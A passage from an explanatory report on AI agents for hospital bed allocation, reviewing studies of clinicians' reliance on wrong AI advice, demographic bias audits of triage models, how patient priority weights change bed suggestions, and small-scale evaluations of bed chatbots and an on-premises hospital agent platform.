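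*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies in this field use written cases. A physician with a written case has all the facts on one page, but a bed manager gets them piecemeal from a screen, telephone calls and nurses. The bed manager might therefore find it harder to notice that a fact is missing from the agent's version.

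### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

Explaining a suggestion could help staff find a mistake in it or make the mistake more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

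The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the other two formats were small and not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare answer). And when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model (30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the bare answer).

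With the ranked list of five possibilities, the radiologists gave the model's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. They followed the top item more often than they followed a single bare answer. An agent that offers a bed manager five beds in order of preference might have the same effect.

Citations can be just as persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the assistant's answer. When the answer was wrong and they saw no support for it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and physicians who already found the answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Still, staff could well scrutinize a wrong suggestion less if the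 bed agent quotes the isolation protocol next to it.

In several other experiments, explanations did not protect people from wrong advice. In a randomised experiment with 111 medical students, misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant gain over having none (Teng, Tan and colleagues, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026). Jabbour and others found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In the Ohio State experiment, some participants saw notes on the patient's data that did not support the algorithm's prediction. These notes had very little influence compared with the prediction, which the screen displayed as a solid red bar, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

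Fluent wording may make wrong advice harder to notice, since a language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly.

Results on displayed confidence are more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating came from three language models of different families, so it was a second opinion rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. That may be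 why it helped, whereas the critic in the bed-planning benchmark, which was a second call to the same model, did not. The physicians saw the rating and the benchmark accuracy together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The source of the information also seems to have mattered in *Engaging with AI* (2025). Participants were better at judging when to follow the advice if they could see the system's confidence in each answer, or if the system asked them questions. Seeing its past performance did not help, and a bed manager could not use such a record to determine whether a particular room is safe.

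Time pressure probably makes checking harder, but these studies do not measure by how much. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave 35 physicians and advanced practice providers simulated emergencies in which some recommendations were deliberately wrong. It compared types of AI support on urgent cases but did not compare rushed staff with unrushed staff. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which a bed manager would rarely have on a busy night.

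Asking staff to decide before they see the advice should at least make them form their own opinion, but they may not keep it. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. A bed manager who decides first also has to search for a bed by hand, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

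### An invented week of 200 suggestions

In an example with invented figures, a bed agent makes 200 suggestions in a week, and 10 of them are wrong. The bed managers catch 60% of the wrong suggestions and refuse 5% of the right ones. Their review cuts the number of wrong placements from 10 to 4, but they refuse about 10 right suggestions in order to stop 6 wrong ones.

If $N$ is the number of suggestions, $e$ the share that are wrong and $c$ the share of wrong ones that staff catch, the number of wrong placements is

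$$N \times e \times (1 - c) = 200 \times 0.05 \times 0.4 = 4$$

The table shows what happens if the agent improves and the managers become less vigilant:

| Wrong suggestions in 200 | Wrong ones caught | Right ones refused | Wrong placements | Good suggestions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 4 | About 10 |
| 5 | 60% | 5% | 2 | About 10 |
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 4 | About 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

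Halving an agent's mistakes may not make patients safer, because managers who get used to its being right may catch fewer of the mistakes that remain. If they catch only one of five, four wrong placements still go through, as many as before. An agent that makes only two mistakes in 200 would cause fewer wrong placements without review than the original agent did with it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistakes remain. Placing two patients on the wrong speciality's ward would probably do less harm than placing one patient with tuberculosis in a shared room.

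It is uncertain how far vigilance would fall. Tajima cites experiments in which lay people guessed the outcomes of speed dates with a computer's help. They agreed with the computer about 75% of the time when its stated accuracy was 60%, and 82% of the time when it was 95%. The rise is modest, and the figures combine agreement with good and bad advice. The pathology tool was wrong in only 2.3% of observations, yet its errors seem to have done little harm. The drop from 60% to 20% in the table is therefore a possibility that a hospital should check for, rather than a forecast.

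The table also assumes that a manager who refuses a suggestion goes on to find a suitable bed. Tajima gives a fuller formula, in which people also make mistakes when they override the software:

$$\text{error} = R(1 - A) + (1 - R)(1 - p)$$

Here $R$ is the share of suggestions that staff follow, $A$ is the software's accuracy and $p$ is the accuracy of the staff's own decisions. The formula treats staff as equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. The invented managers are not, but the second term still applies to them. If their own choices are right 90% of the time, the 15 or 16 refusals in the first row lead to one or two more wrong placements.

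### What a bed manager needs in order to refuse

A bed manager who spent two minutes checking each of the 200 suggestions would need 6 hours and 40 minutes. A hospital that buys an agent to save time may be reluctant to provide this. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that some nurses already object to hospitals investing in AI while wards remain short of staff. If managers don't have time to check the agent's suggestions, their approval adds little.

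The manager also needs information that does not come from the agent. If the agent's summary leaves out the flu swab, the manager won't discover this by rereading the summary, but might by reading the original request or calling the emergency nurse. Similarly, the manager can check whether room 312 is really free by asking the ward nurse, who can look inside, but not by asking the agent.

Competence also matters, although the evidence is mixed on what it consists of. Experience helped in the wound, mammogram and eardrum studies. But the most experienced mammogram readers still did much worse after wrong suggestions, and AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from a software mistake. Wrong advice also lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial, even though they had taken a 20-hour course. A bed manager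 probably needs to know the hospital's own rules and wards more than language models in general.

Staff might lose the knowledge they need to notice wrong advice if they stop using it. The review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people can come to accept an automated answer instead of doing their own search and analysis. The experiments with wrong advice compare answers on a short series of cases, so they do not measure whether skill declines over months of use. Such a decline is a plausible risk for bed managers. A hospital could measure it by giving its managers the same kind of test cases, without the agent, before the agent is introduced and a year later.

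A manager who spots a mistake must be free to act on it. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends clear procedures for overriding wrong recommendations and for raising concerns without fear of professional consequences. It also recommends that hospitals not hold nurses solely accountable for a system's limitations. Formal authority to override a recommendation is of little use if every refusal requires a written justification while acceptance takes one click, or if the hospital ranks managers by how quickly they fill beds.

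Managers should be protected from penalties even when their refusals turn out to be mistaken. In the invented week, about 10 of the 15 or 16 suggestions they refused were good. If the hospital reprimanded managers for these refusals, they would soon refuse less often and would probably let more wrong suggestions through. A hospital that cannot give its managers the time, information and freedom to refuse should judge the agent by the ten mistakes it makes before review, because it has no good reason to expect that only four will reach patients.

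## Who gets priority in the agent's suggestions?

When there are more patients than beds, somebody has to rank the patients, and the rules on isolation, speciality and sex don't determine that order. Whoever writes the ranking into the software makes a value judgement, even if they think of it as a technical setting. A bed manager who knows the rules can recognise a placement that breaks one, but will find it harder to fault a suggestion that follows the rules and leaves another patient, equally suitable for the bed, in the emergency department.

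### What the first optimiser aimed for

The optimiser in the 2021 Porto Alegre prototype aimed to place as many patients as possible and to put critical patients near the nurses' office. Both aims are sensible, but maximising the number of patients placed doesn't determine who goes first, as the case of Ana, Bruno and Clara showed.

A careless combination of the two aims could favour the less sick patient. Suppose the program adds 1 for each patient it places and subtracts 0.01 for every metre between a critical patient's bed and the nurses' office. If the only free bed is 10 metres away, giving it to a critical patient scores 0.9 and giving it to anyone else scores 1. The program would leave the critical patient waiting, because a patient without a bed has no distance to subtract. The published account of the prototype doesn't include the formula, and the developers may well have avoided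 this problem.

Staff who tried the prototype chatbot at Hospital Conceição and Hospital São Lucas asked for it to take patients' priorities into account. The São Lucas staff also wanted it to give patients leaving intensive care precedence over others who need the same type of bed, and to distinguish between public, insured and private beds.

Clinical priority is a matter of degree, so a program can weigh it against other things, such as time spent waiting. Precedence for patients leaving intensive care, taken literally, is absolute, so such a patient would go first even if somebody in the emergency department had waited 20 hours. Insurance rules affect who waits, even though they only match patients to beds. If the public beds are full and the insured beds are not, an agent that follows every rule gives a mildly ill insured patient a bed at once and leaves a sicker public patient in the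 queue, without ever comparing the two.

### One bed for Elisa or Davi

Suppose one medical bed is free and the rules allow either Elisa or Davi to have it. Elisa is sicker and has waited three hours. Davi is less ill but has waited nine. The hospital rates urgency, $u$, from 0 to 1, and divides the hours waited by 12 to get a waiting score, $t$. It combines them using a weight, $w$:

$$\text{score} = w \times u + (1 - w) \times t$$

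Elisa has an urgency of 0.8 and a waiting score of 0.25. Davi has 0.5 and 0.75. The patient with the higher total gets the bed:

| Weight on urgency | Elisa's score | Davi's score | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.625 | Davi |
| 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.600 | Davi |
| 0.65 | 0.608 | 0.588 | Elisa |
| 0.80 | 0.690 | 0.550 | Elisa |

The agent's suggestion switches from one patient to the other at a weight of 0.625, although nothing about either patient has changed. A committee that chose 0.60 would struggle to explain why it hadn't chosen 0.65.

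The scale for waiting time matters as much as the weight. If a programmer divides the hours by 24 instead of 12, both waiting scores halve, and at a weight of 0.60 Elisa now leads by 0.53 to 0.45. This changes the effect of the weight the committee agreed on, even though the number in the file stays the same.

A chatbot can easily hide all this. If the bed manager asks who should have the bed, it might suggest Davi because the bed matches his speciality, sex and level of care. That is equally true of Elisa, so the reply doesn't explain why Davi gets the bed before her. If the manager asks only where Davi can go, the reply may not mention Elisa at all. It would be more honest to name her, give her urgency and waiting time, and add that a slightly higher weight on urgency would put her first. With scores as close as 0.58 and 0.60, the agent should probably call it a tie and leave the choice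 to the manager.

### Asking language models for the weights

The weight in the formula is at least a number that somebody can look up. A hospital could instead ask a language model which patient should go first, or what the weight should be. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' stated preferences are stable enough for this. They used three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, on two planning problems. Both problems involved trading patients' waiting time against a hospital's resources, though neither was bed allocation.

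The first problem was scheduling appointments at a clinic. Three agents, all running the smallest model, played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first the ratings looked reasonable. The agents rated waiting time as more important when the clinic description showed longer waits. In all 12 comparisons (three agents under four conditions), each agent gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other agents did.

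The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. When they exchanged only scores, the role difference survived clearly in 3 of the 12 comparisons and reversed in 6. When they also exchanged arguments, it survived in 1 and reversed in 3. Averaging the scores by a fixed rule, an established way of combining experts' ratings, necessarily kept all 12 differences because it moves everyone towards the middle without changing their order. A hospital might set up a "patient" agent and an "operations" agent to argue over each bed so that both interests are represented, but on this evidence the argument could erase the difference between them.

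In the second problem, agents with patient, physician and operations roles chose between ways of running a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. Longer opening hours shortened the average wait but took more resources. Boresta and colleagues showed each pair of options twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table gives the share of pairs for which the agent chose the same option both times, on pairs set aside for testing:

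| Role | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 26% | 35% |
| Physician | 19% | 29% |
| Operations | 23% | 61% |

Tossing a coin would give consistent choices on about half the pairs. Most of these agents were less consistent than that because they tended to pick whichever option came first. The 9B model picked the first option in 85% to 90% of the comparisons. In 6 of 30 extra choices, it picked an option with both a longer wait and longer opening hours, and each time the better option was listed second. The 27B model made no such mistakes. However, knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions of an agent's choice, compared with knowing the order alone, for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

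The study also contains a real example of the problem with Elisa and Davi. For the 27B operations agent, two ways of estimating the weight on waiting time from the same answers gave 0.645 and 0.662, and the best plan changes at 0.658. The best plan was therefore to open the unit for 48 hours a week under one estimate and 56 under the other. The average wait differed by about one minute, and the two plans were almost equally good by the study's own measure. A disagreement like this matters more when the choice is between two patients, because the one ranked second doesn't get the bed.

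Boresta and colleagues did not compare the agents' preferences with those of real patients or staff, so even a stable weight might not have matched the priorities of anyone at the hospital. They tested only one family of fairly small models, with extended reasoning turned off in the emergency department problem. The 27B model did better than the 9B, and a current frontier model might do better still. A hospital can easily test its own agent by asking it to choose between Elisa and Davi, then between Davi and Elisa. If the choice changes with the order of the names, the agent has no usable preference between them.

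### Changing only who the patient is

An agent could give the same answer every time it sees the same case and still be unfair. To test for unfairness, researchers take a case, change only one detail, such as the patient's sex or housing, and see whether the model's advice changes. Most of these experiments concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient in the emergency department needs attention.

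*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Omar and others gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and more often recommended advanced imaging for patients with high incomes. The tests all used written cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the investigators next plan to simulate multi-step clinical conversations. These would be closer to how a bed agent works.

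Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, focused on patients' sex. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two versions in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale used in American hospitals that runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In another test, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both versions.

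| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with different levels, details removed | Times the woman's level was less urgent, for each time the man's was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nemotron gave the two versions of a case different levels 63.5% of the time even with the details removed, when the versions should be almost identical. Most of its changes were therefore probably random. That would be a good reason not to let it rank patients, but it isn't evidence of sexism, so the first column of figures shouldn't be read as a measure of bias. The last column is more informative. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4% (calculated from the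 published figures), and this imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the details.

Telling the models to ignore demographic details was much less reliable than removing them. The instruction brought Gemini's ratio down to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. It also roughly tripled the share of differing pairs for Mistral and nearly quadrupled it for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all five models' agreement with the triage nurses.

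Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested a wider range of details on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one line to each case, such as the family's insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore it. Even large and medically trained models often changed their answers. When the line concerned demographics or living conditions, GPT-OSS-120B did so more than half the time, and one medical model with 27 billion parameters did so more than 70% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on triage cases changed about 5% of its answers. It also rarely changed its answers on a second set of 245 handbook cases, but its training data included 245 handbook-style cases, so the second test may not have been independent.

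Some of these changes come from adding any line, regardless of its content. Before that extra training, the small model changed 19% of its answers when the line listed English as the family's language and 26% when it listed a need for an interpreter. Comparing two versions of the same line is fairer. When the line described stable housing, this model made 18.2% of cases less urgent and 0.6% more urgent. When it described homelessness, the model made about 2.6% less urgent and 15.6% more urgent. The model treated homeless children as more urgent, which matches what Omar and others found for homeless patients.

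Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a bias that affects only some combinations. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each patient by combining two sexes with six racial groups. They found larger differences between men and women in some racial groups than in others. They counted every change as bias but acknowledged that a patient's sex can sometimes justify a different triage decision.

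### How much of this applies to beds

None of these experiments asked a model to choose who gets a bed, so their percentages are not estimates for a bed agent. Staff also know more about a patient by the time the patient needs a bed than at triage, and a model given those extra clinical facts might rely less on who the patient is.

A biased triage level can still affect the bed queue if the hospital uses it to measure urgency. At a weight of 0.65, Elisa gets the bed if her urgency is 0.8, but Davi gets it if hers is 0.7. The models in *EQUITRIAGE* also had trouble identifying the sickest patients of either sex. Gemini put 1.6% of cases in the most urgent level, whereas the nurses put 16.8% there. A queue based on Gemini's levels would mostly fail to distinguish critical patients from very sick ones.

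When only one bed is free, overestimating a patient's urgency isn't clearly safer than underestimating it, although researchers usually regard it as the safer mistake in triage. Moving one patient up the list moves another down. If a model ranks homeless patients higher than their illness justifies, a sicker patient with a home may wait longer.

Removing personal details is also harder in bed allocation. A bed agent needs the patient's sex and age to choose a shared room, and at São Lucas it needs the insurance category. A hospital could rank patients without the details that shouldn't affect their priority, then use those details only to match each patient to a room. But age is clinically relevant, so removing it from the ranking loses useful information. When Young and Matthews removed age along with name and sex, all five models agreed less well with the nurses, though Gemini's agreement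 fell only slightly.

A patient's insurance might also affect advice in ways unrelated to the hospital's bed rules. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, reports that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients. Crowding may justify relaxing a soft rule, but it doesn't make patients less ill. Yet when Aljohani and colleagues added a line about a busy night or weekend, even their specially trained model rated 10.5% of cases as less urgent.

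Bias can enter before anyone asks for a bed, because some hospitals predict admissions so that they can prepare beds early. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that a conventional prediction model missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients who needed admission when race was an input. If a hospital used such predictions to prepare beds, those patients would probably get theirs later, even if the agent ranked everyone fairly.

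A hospital could test its own agent directly without much difficulty, using invented patients such as Elisa and Davi and the method in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*. In that study, Gandhi and Balas (2026) had a GPT-5 model make 30,618 choices, each between two patients competing for a clinical resource. They varied eight demographic and social attributes while keeping need, prognosis and expected benefit the same, and their analysis allowed for the order in which the patients appeared.

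### Weights, judgement and efficiency

One view is that the hospital should write its priorities down as weights. Staff and patients can then argue about whether urgency should count for 0.60 or 0.65, and an auditor can calculate who would have waited less under the other figure. Boresta and colleagues make the related argument that decision support should be transparent when the stakes are high. However, an audit can show that the hospital applied 0.60 consistently, but not that 0.60 was right. Publishing the formula also makes it easier to game. If doctors learn that urgency counts most, some will rate their own patients as more urgent, and patients with more scrupulous doctors will wait longer.

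Others would let staff decide the order. The Hospital Conceição staff who tried the prototype thought a system that allocated beds without a final human decision would not be viable. A nurse may know that Davi has become confused in the noisy corridor, or that Elisa has been stable since noon, and no formula will include everything of this kind. But prejudice can also affect staff decisions. Young and Matthews cite a comparison of matched cases in which African American patients received less urgent triage scores than white patients and waited longer. If nobody records why one patient went first, a hospital can't easily tell whether the decision reflected good judgement or bias.

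A third consideration is the patients who haven't arrived yet. The São Lucas staff's request makes sense for these patients, because moving somebody out of intensive care frees a bed that the next critical patient may need. Similar reasoning favours short stays. Suppose Davi needs the bed for two days and Elisa for eight. Putting Davi first keeps the total wait down, because Elisa then waits two days, whereas he would wait eight if she went first. But if another patient with a two-day stay arrives every two days, the same reasoning puts each of them ahead of Elisa, and she never gets the bed. A real hospital has many beds, so the effect would be weaker, but it would still fall on people with long stays, who are often old or frail.

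Length of stay can also reflect things other than illness. A homeless patient may stay longer because there is nowhere safe to send them, and would then rank lower. Aljohani and colleagues describe a similar problem in a widely used American algorithm that took healthcare costs as a sign of how ill people were. It underestimated Black patients' needs because less money had been spent on their care.

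Explicit weights seem the best starting point, mainly because the alternatives also use weights, but hidden ones. The hospital would need to let staff override the ranking and record their reasons, and someone other than the programmer should approve any change to the weights. The hospital should also set a maximum wait, after which a patient like Elisa goes to the front of the queue for any bed she is allowed to have, however many short-stay patients are also waiting.

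## How have such systems been tested?

Hospital staff have tried the Porto Alegre bed agents in three evaluations, with five participants in the first and two in each of the others. Some people may have taken part more than once. Each time, the developers asked participants for their opinions but did not measure how often the advice was right or compare bed allocation with and without the agents.

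### Five interviews

Two bed-allocation professionals at Hospital Conceição were the first to try the 2021 prototype, each separately. Two more then tried it together at Hospital São Lucas, followed by a doctor who advises another hospital. The beds, doctors and patients in the prototype were all simulated. Participants allocated beds, asked the chatbot to validate the allocation, and gave their views on its replies in an interview.

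All five said they would use it. The Conceição staff found it extremely easy to talk to and said the problems it reported were the ones they look for in practice. The São Lucas staff were willing to use it if they didn't have to talk to it much, and wanted recommendations only on request. The doctor expected it to make allocation faster and more consistent.

Many of their suggestions had little to do with checking rules. The São Lucas staff wanted a warning when a patient had been in intensive care for more than 8 days, when a discharged patient was still in the bed after 30 minutes, or when a bed had been closed for more than 24 hours. The doctor wanted a forecast of free beds for the next six hours. They apparently lose a lot of time finding out which beds are free or soon will be, and even a perfect rule checker would not help with that.

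Two of the five participants were poorly placed to judge the rules independently. One, a nurse at Conceição, had explained the rules to the developers. The other, a doctor, had helped write the developers' other source, the Health Ministry's manual, and so was partly judging their own work when they said that the rules matched current practice. The São Lucas staff, who had supplied none of the rules, pointed out that the chatbot also needed the rules on private insurance.

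The interviews also concern an older version of the software, so they provide no evidence about the new validator or the optimiser. The developers claim that the later version addresses all the suggestions, but the improvements they describe don't include the warnings about long stays and closed beds, and the developers leave several queries that staff wanted to future work.

### Two accounts of one questionnaire

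The next evaluation took place online at Hospital São Lucas. The participants were a bed management administrator with nine years in the job and a medical coordinator with one year. They watched a video about the system and then tried it by themselves on a made-up hospital with 40 beds, 35 inpatients and 6 bed requests. Afterwards they answered eight questions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and could add suggestions.

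Two published accounts of the participants' answers contradict each other. According to the 2023 paper by Engelmann and colleagues, both participants agreed that the chatbot's answers were easy to understand. According to Engelmann's thesis, completed in December 2022, one of them strongly disagreed. The accounts also differ on whether the chatbot could say if a bed suited a patient and clearly explain why. Both participants agreed that it could in the paper's account, but in the thesis one agreed and the other disagreed.

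The participants' jobs and experience are the same in both accounts, so this is almost certainly the same questionnaire. The thesis seems more reliable here because it gives a reason for the strong disagreement, which is that the chatbot's explanations sometimes did not match the hospital's real reasons. The paper reports the same mismatch, yet also reports that both participants found the answers clear. This is possible, since a person can understand an explanation and know that it is wrong, but anyone who read only the paper would get too favourable a picture.

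The thesis also includes a log of every request that the two participants made. The administrator made only one, for a bed for a patient called Marisa da Costa, and declined the chatbot's suggestion of bed 402b. The medical coordinator sent 11 messages, including the ones that ended with a bed assignment for Vitor Almeida that broke two rules.

Neither log contains a question about whether a particular bed suits a particular patient, and nobody registered an exception. The questionnaire covered both functions, but participants had presumably only seen them in the video, so their answers may be opinions about a demonstration. The administrator's view that the chatbot could validate an allocation and explain which rules the allocation broke may also be based on the demonstration, since he never asked the chatbot to do this.

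### Real data, ten requests

For the third evaluation, the hospital supplied real data on 80 beds, 45 inpatients, 42 bed requests and 65 infections. Engelmann invited two specialists from the hospital, with 6 and 22 years' experience of bed allocation, one attending in person and the other by video call. The developers showed them example questions, the specialists decided together what to ask, and the developers typed it in.

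Apart from greetings, the log contains ten requests. Seven concern patient 2044429 and bed 3132, for which the nurse made an exception. The other three were for the smallest room with the fewest patients, the largest room with the most, and a free bed for a woman. Nobody asked the system to validate a plan or find an optimised allocation. Nobody asked about a patient with an infection either, although the data contained 65 infections and staff in the previous evaluation had complained that the infection rules were missing.

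The specialists agreed or strongly agreed with all the statements put to them. The statements came from researcher Philip Cohen's list of desirable features for dialogue systems, such as handling several users at once and working out what a user wants without being told. The specialists could see that the chatbot dealt with two users, but they were much less able to judge whether it "reasons about what the user is trying to do", because that depends on the software's internal workings. Because the developers did the typing, the session doesn't show whether the chatbot would have understood a bed manager's own wording.

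One log entry shows why somebody needs to check answers as well as rate them. The communication agent recorded a question about the smallest room with the most patients, but the assistant looked up the largest room with the most patients and answered "759". The entry may only be mislabelled, but it is hard to be sure because Engelmann does not report comparing the answer with the hospital's data.

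After the evaluation with fictitious data, the hospital's managers asked the developers to help put the system into daily use once it could exchange data with the hospital's own software. The plan was to correct the rules, test the system on real data and then connect it. The thesis reports the test on real data but no deployment. The managers' request is good evidence that they wanted better software, but it provides little evidence about safety because staff had found during the evaluation that important rules were missing.

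### What a few opinions can establish

One experienced bed manager is enough to establish that a rule is missing. The São Lucas questionnaire did this for infections and health plans, and it was probably the most useful result of the three evaluations. A handful of people cannot establish that nothing else is missing. If a problem would affect a share $p$ of users, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants runs into it is

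$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a problem affects half of all users, the chance that at least one participant in a trial will encounter it is 97% with five participants and 75% with two. For a problem that affects 5% of users, the chance is 23% with five participants and about 10% with two. Small trials therefore tend to find only common problems, and some of the worst errors in bed allocation, such as confusing two patients with the same name, are probably rare.

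Agreement between two people is also weak evidence of what their colleagues would think. If only 22% of all staff liked the chatbot, two staff picked at random would still both like it about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The participants were not a random sample, and for the test on real data Engelmann chose people for their experience. Experienced staff are the right people to ask about missing rules, but they may find the chatbot easier to follow than a new nurse on a night shift would.

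The developers didn't test whether participants could find planted mistakes, so the participants' approval doesn't show that they would have noticed wrong advice. The experiments on reliance suggest that many clinicians don't notice it.

### An agent platform at Hokkaido University Hospital

Some hospitals now run language-model agents on their networks, mostly for tasks other than bed allocation. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has run on the network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo since 14 September 2026. It uses Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on a single server inside the hospital, so patient data doesn't have to leave the building. Staff can ask about hospital documents or attach files, and the agent searches, runs calculations and returns charts or tables.

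The 13 work scenarios for LLENS include advising someone who has pricked a finger on a used needle, grading the side effects of chemotherapy and plotting the number of falls on each ward. LLENS does not allocate beds, and none of the scenarios concerns them. The platform is not yet connected to the electronic health record, so staff have to export any patient data they want it to use. The study is still useful for bed allocation agents because it shows what a careful technical test can and cannot reveal.

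In the main test, the model answered each of 180 questions three times. The questions were about material such as hospital manuals, clinical guidelines and fee rules. The model got 10.7% right with no documents, 81.3% when the software ran one search and gave it the ten best passages, and 97.2% when it could search and read the documents itself.

The average combines very different scores for different types of question. With its own search tools, the model correctly answered every question that required looking up a single fact, but only 87.8% of those that required filtering or counting, such as listing every item that meets a condition. With the ten passages, it correctly answered only 16.7% of the filtering and counting questions. Bed managers might look up a single fact, such as "Is bed 312 free?", but they also ask many filtering questions, such as "Which free isolation rooms on medical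 wards can take a woman tonight?" A bed agent might score higher than 87.8% because bed records are more orderly than manuals, but a hospital should ask for the score on filtering questions separately.

Running each question three times also exposed inconsistent answers. Only 2.8% of the individual answers were wrong, but 11 of the 180 questions (6%) had a wrong answer in at least one run. A bed agent that passes a test case once may therefore fail it later.

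Some questions had no answer in the documents, and the right response was to say so. When the model had no documents, it got all of these questions right because it replied that the information was unavailable. Similarly, a bed agent that replied "no suitable bed" to every request would identify every infeasible one. Its score on infeasible requests is therefore informative only alongside its score on feasible ones.

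Enda and colleagues also checked the automatic grader's verdicts and found 18 that were wrong, but correcting them changed the results only slightly. One reference answer matched the document collection, but the collection contained an error introduced when the team converted the original file. Similarly, a test of a bed-allocation agent could mark an answer as correct because it matches the bed record, even though the record is an hour out of date.

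Another test checked whether the model used the expected tools in each of the 13 scenarios. In 12 of them, it did so in all four runs. In the falls scenario, it checked its own chart in only three of the four runs and gave the user the finished file in two. The test did not assess whether the answers were correct. A similar test could check whether a bed agent queries the record before it suggests a bed. That step is necessary for good advice but doesn't guarantee it.

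The team that built the document collection also wrote the questions, with first drafts from two Claude models, so other people's questions might be harder. The lead author founded and owns shares in the company that helped develop the web application. Enda and colleagues ran the tests before the platform moved to the hospital network. They have no results yet on how staff use it, whether it saves them time or what happens to patients. They plan to study these while connecting the platform to the health record, starting with the time it takes to register cases.

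### How to read a claim about faster beds

Some hospitals run a patient-flow command centre, where the people in charge of beds, transfers and cleaning work together using live data. The software may predict discharges or assign beds automatically. If a vendor claims that its agent cut the average wait for a bed from ten hours to seven, the claim is unverified until someone with no stake in the product has examined the data. Even if the numbers are accurate, the agent may not have caused the change.

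Hospitals tend to buy such systems after a bad winter, and the next winter is often better anyway. The hospital may also have opened a ward in the same year. A comparison with a similar hospital that did not buy the agent helps with both problems, at least if the comparison hospital also had a bad winter and a new ward. If its wait fell from ten hours to eight over the same period, the estimated effect of the agent is

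$$(10 - 7) - (10 - 8) = 1 \text{ hour}$$

The estimated effect is a third of what the vendor claimed. The estimate assumes that waits at the two hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if they had moved together for several years beforehand. A better test would introduce the agent on different wards in a random order, so that wards with and without it could be compared over the same winter.

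A command centre is also hard to evaluate because it usually changes several things at once. If a hospital puts the bed office next to the transport team, hires more nurses for it and installs an agent, a good evaluation of the whole package could show that waits fell but not that the agent contributed. To test the agent's contribution, evaluators would need to switch it off for some shifts and keep everything else the same.

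Measured waiting times also depend on which event counts as the end of the wait. An agent that assigns beds before they have been cleaned will shorten the time from request to assignment, but patients will wait in the emergency department as long as before. The time until the patient is in a usable bed is a better measure, but it can also improve for a bad reason, since the quickest way to shorten the queue is to put more patients on the wrong ward. An evaluation that reports waiting times without the number of these outliers and of repeat moves omits much of the agent's possible effect.

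### Testing in stages

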